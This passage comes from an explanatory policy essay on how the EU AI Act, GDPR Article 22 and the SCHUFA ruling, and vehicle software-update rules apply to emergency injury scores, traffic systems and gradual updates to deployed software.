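- In an automatic crash call, no natural person may have called at all. The draft covers predictions made without a call only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send help. A company could describe its score as background information, although this would be hard to maintain if its own instructions told dispatchers to act on a risk of 20%.
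- The score may not legally be AI. OnStar's published model uses logistic regression, and the Commission's separate guidelines of 2025 on the definition of an AI system put some uses of that method outside the Act. The American definition would include it.
- Software built into a car may come mainly under the EU's vehicle approval rules, while the same software on a server would not. A program that sorts patients could also be a medical device, which leads to high-risk status by another route.

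Apple's Crash Detection probably falls outside point 5(d), since it calls for help and leaves the operator to decide what to send. A satellite that warns of fires would too, unless its alerts were meant to determine where crews go.

How the law treats other cases from earlier sections depends heavily on the list of uses. The Commission classes software as high-risk if it flags applications for sickness benefit for further investigation, even though an official then takes over, because a flag can delay or prevent payment. Estonia's mowing software produces a similar flag, but a farm subsidy may not count as an "essential" public benefit. France's pool detector is probably outside the list, because taxation is not one of the eight areas in Annex III and the law enforcement category covers crime rather than administrative work.

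The draft classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk if a member state has officially designated the operator as critical. It excludes analysis that improves traffic flow but neither directly triggers changes nor protects anyone's physical safety. Google could probably change its routing objective in European cities, as it did in ten American ones, without entering the high-risk category.

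### New dates, and a gap for older systems

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope reported that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products.

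These dates matter for small steps because, under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. A company could release an injury predictor in November 2027, improve it a little every month and claim that no single month's change was significant. Under the Act as passed in 2024, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly. That should include systems for many emergency centres, but a private call service might be able to rely on the exception for longer.

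### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

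The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee sign whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed it on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor rating for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

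The judges worried that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

An emergency centre that draws strongly on an injury score might be in a similar position to the bank. An unconscious driver can't consent, and Article 22 has no exception for protecting someone's life, although the GDPR accepts that elsewhere as a reason to use personal data. A country that wanted scores to determine the response would probably need a law authorising it. It is unclear whether judges would extend a ruling about credit scores to injury scores.

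"Strongly" is vague too, and how often dispatchers agree with the score doesn't show how much they rely on it. Suppose they agree with it in 95 of 100 crashes. They hardly rely on it if they would have reached the same judgement without it in 93 of them, but they rely on it heavily if they would have done so in only 60. A centre could find out by having dispatchers in a sample of calls record their own judgement before they see the score.

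People can also come to rely more on software that has not changed. French officials discard more than half of the pool detector's results, so they are making decisions. If staff cuts left them only a few seconds for each photograph and they began to approve nearly everything, their check could become a formality. Article 22 might then apply to tax bills it had not covered before.

Article 22 itself may change, because on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the change had disappeared from a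 draft compromise between member states. That draft was not final, and Article 22 keeps its original wording unless Parliament and the member states adopt an amendment.

### Do the rules on updates catch a series of them?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a **substantial modification** after release. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects whether the system still meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

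Suppose an injury predictor identifies 73% of severely injured people when it passes its assessment, and ten updates each lower this by one percentage point. A test with a few dozen severe injuries can't detect a drop of one point, so the provider could believe in good faith that each update is harmless while the figure falls to 63%. Comparing the newest version with the one that passed would reveal the loss if the test included enough cases.

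The definition mentions the initial assessment, which is a good reason to make that comparison. But it also mentions "a change", so a provider could examine one update at a time. Providers must monitor their systems after release, which should reveal the decline if they obtain patients' medical records. OnStar's researchers had trouble getting those records even for a field test.

The bigger gap is in the oversight of systems that started outside the high-risk category, like the transcription tool. They have no initial assessment to compare with, so their providers must notice when an update gives the product a new purpose. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that avoided the rules, but only after they learn what changed. The European Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list in Annex III. Because that review covers kinds of use, the Commission could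 add navigation apps as a category, but the review would not detect a change in an individual app.

Vehicle regulators control updates more closely. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. For every update, the manufacturer must record which software the cars had before and after it. It must also assess whether the update affects any approved system, and whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were not present or enabled when the authorities approved that type of vehicle. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it.

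Reviewing cumulative changes requires a fixed starting point, such as the vehicle as approved. After the twentieth update, the manufacturer has to compare the vehicle's functions with those the authorities approved, not just with those after the nineteenth. Inspectors can also use the records to add up the changes later.

The manufacturer makes most of these assessments itself, though, and mainly checks whether the car still meets the technical rules. Turning off lane-change confirmation would clearly count as altering a function. A series of slightly more lenient driver-monitoring settings might stay within the approved limits while drivers became less and less attentive. The regulation covers vehicles, not phones, so it doesn't apply to Gemini in a phone's map app or to Apple's Crash Detection. The United States has not adopted it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA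 usually steps in after problems appear, as it did with the Autopilot recall.

The American memorandum on the use of AI has the widest definition of change. In it, Vought counts a change in the "conditions or context" of use as a significant modification if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies must reassess high-impact systems after such a change and at scheduled intervals, and monitor them for changes in context between assessments. A federal ambulance service that relied on a navigation app might therefore have to reassess it once most other drivers were following the app onto the same side streets, even if the software had not changed.
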